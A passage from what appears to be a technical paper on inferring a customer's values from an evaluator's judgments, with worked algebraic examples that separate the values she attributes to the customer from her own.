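If the first condition fails, the attributed values can change without affecting any judgment. If the second fails, a change in the evaluator's own values can exactly cancel a change in the attributed ones. Now suppose both conditions hold, and that changing the attributed values by d and the evaluator's own values by e leaves every judgment the same. Then A·d = −B·e is a pattern that both parts can produce, so it must be zero, and d must be zero because A loses no information. B can lose information because the learner doesn't need to recover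 the evaluator's own values.

The second condition also sets a minimum number of items. If the engineer judges the hand by two features, and each part can produce two independent patterns of judgments, the learner needs at least four items, though meeting this minimum doesn't guarantee success.

If the evaluator applies her own values and those she attributes to the customer to the same features, with fixed weights, the learner cannot separate the two. Let F be the features she believes each clip shows, with A = wF for the attributed values and B = (1 − w)F for her own. When w is less than 1, a change of −wd/(1 − w) in her own values cancels any change d in the attributed values. Without limits on her own values, the customer's could therefore be anything, even though the learner knows w.

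Adding the side view solves only one of the two problems. Suppose the engineer gives the same scores of 5 and 0, and w is 0.5. We can still infer from the side view that grasping contributes 5 and being near contributes 0. But she may think that the customer values grasping at 10 while she doesn't care about it, or the reverse, or she may put both values at 5. More camera angles would not separate these possibilities, because she sees the same thing in each clip whether she is judging it for herself or for the customer.

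Hiring a second engineer doesn't help by itself. Even if both engineers attribute the same values to the customer, the second engineer's own values are also unknown, so the learner can offset any change in its estimate of the attributed values by changing its estimate of hers, and still fit her judgments. When several judges rated the same people, the learner could make progress only by assuming something about how the judges' values or errors were related.

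### Items and information that separate them

To meet the second condition, the learner needs judgments in which the two parts respond differently. It could give the engineer two sets of instructions for the same clip. Suppose that when it asks what the customer would say, the attributed values get a weight of 0.8, and when it asks for a professional opinion, they get 0.4. Let x be what the clip is worth by the attributed values and y what it is worth by her own. If she scores it 7 under the first instruction and 5 under the second, then

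0.8x + 0.2y = 7

0.4x + 0.6y = 5

Multiplying the first equation by 3 and subtracting the second gives 2x = 16, so x is 8 and y is 3. If the learner does this for enough clips to tell the features apart, it can recover all the attributed values. Asking her what she wants for herself is an extreme case of this method, where the attributed values get no weight.

The weights need to be far apart. If they were 0.6 and 0.5, the learner would calculate x as five times the first score minus four times the second, so an error of 0.2 in the first score would change x by a point. With weights of 0.8 and 0.4, the same error changes x by only 0.3. The learner must also know the weights, and the engineer must keep the same beliefs and values under both instructions.

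The learner may be able to recover some attributed values without any special instructions. Suppose the engineer has her own views about speed but none about colour. Her judgments of hands that differ only in colour then depend on what she thinks the customer wants, so the learner can recover how much she thinks the customer values colour, while the value of speed remains ambiguous. To do this, the learner must know in advance that she doesn't care about colour.

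Information about the customer can also separate the two parts. Suppose the hand is noisy and w is 0.5. The engineer scores the noise −4 when the learner tells her the customer will work beside the hand, and −1 when it tells her the customer will work in a different building. If the noise can't affect the customer in a different building, the −1 comes only from her own dislike of noise. It is half of her own value, so that value is −2. The other −3 in the first score is half of the value she attributes to the customer, so that value is −6.

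This works only if her own dislike of noise has nothing to do with the customer. If she dislikes it because she thinks nobody should have to work beside a noisy machine, her own objection will also disappear when the customer is in another building. She will score the second case 0, and the learner will overestimate the customer's supposed dislike of noise, putting it at −8.
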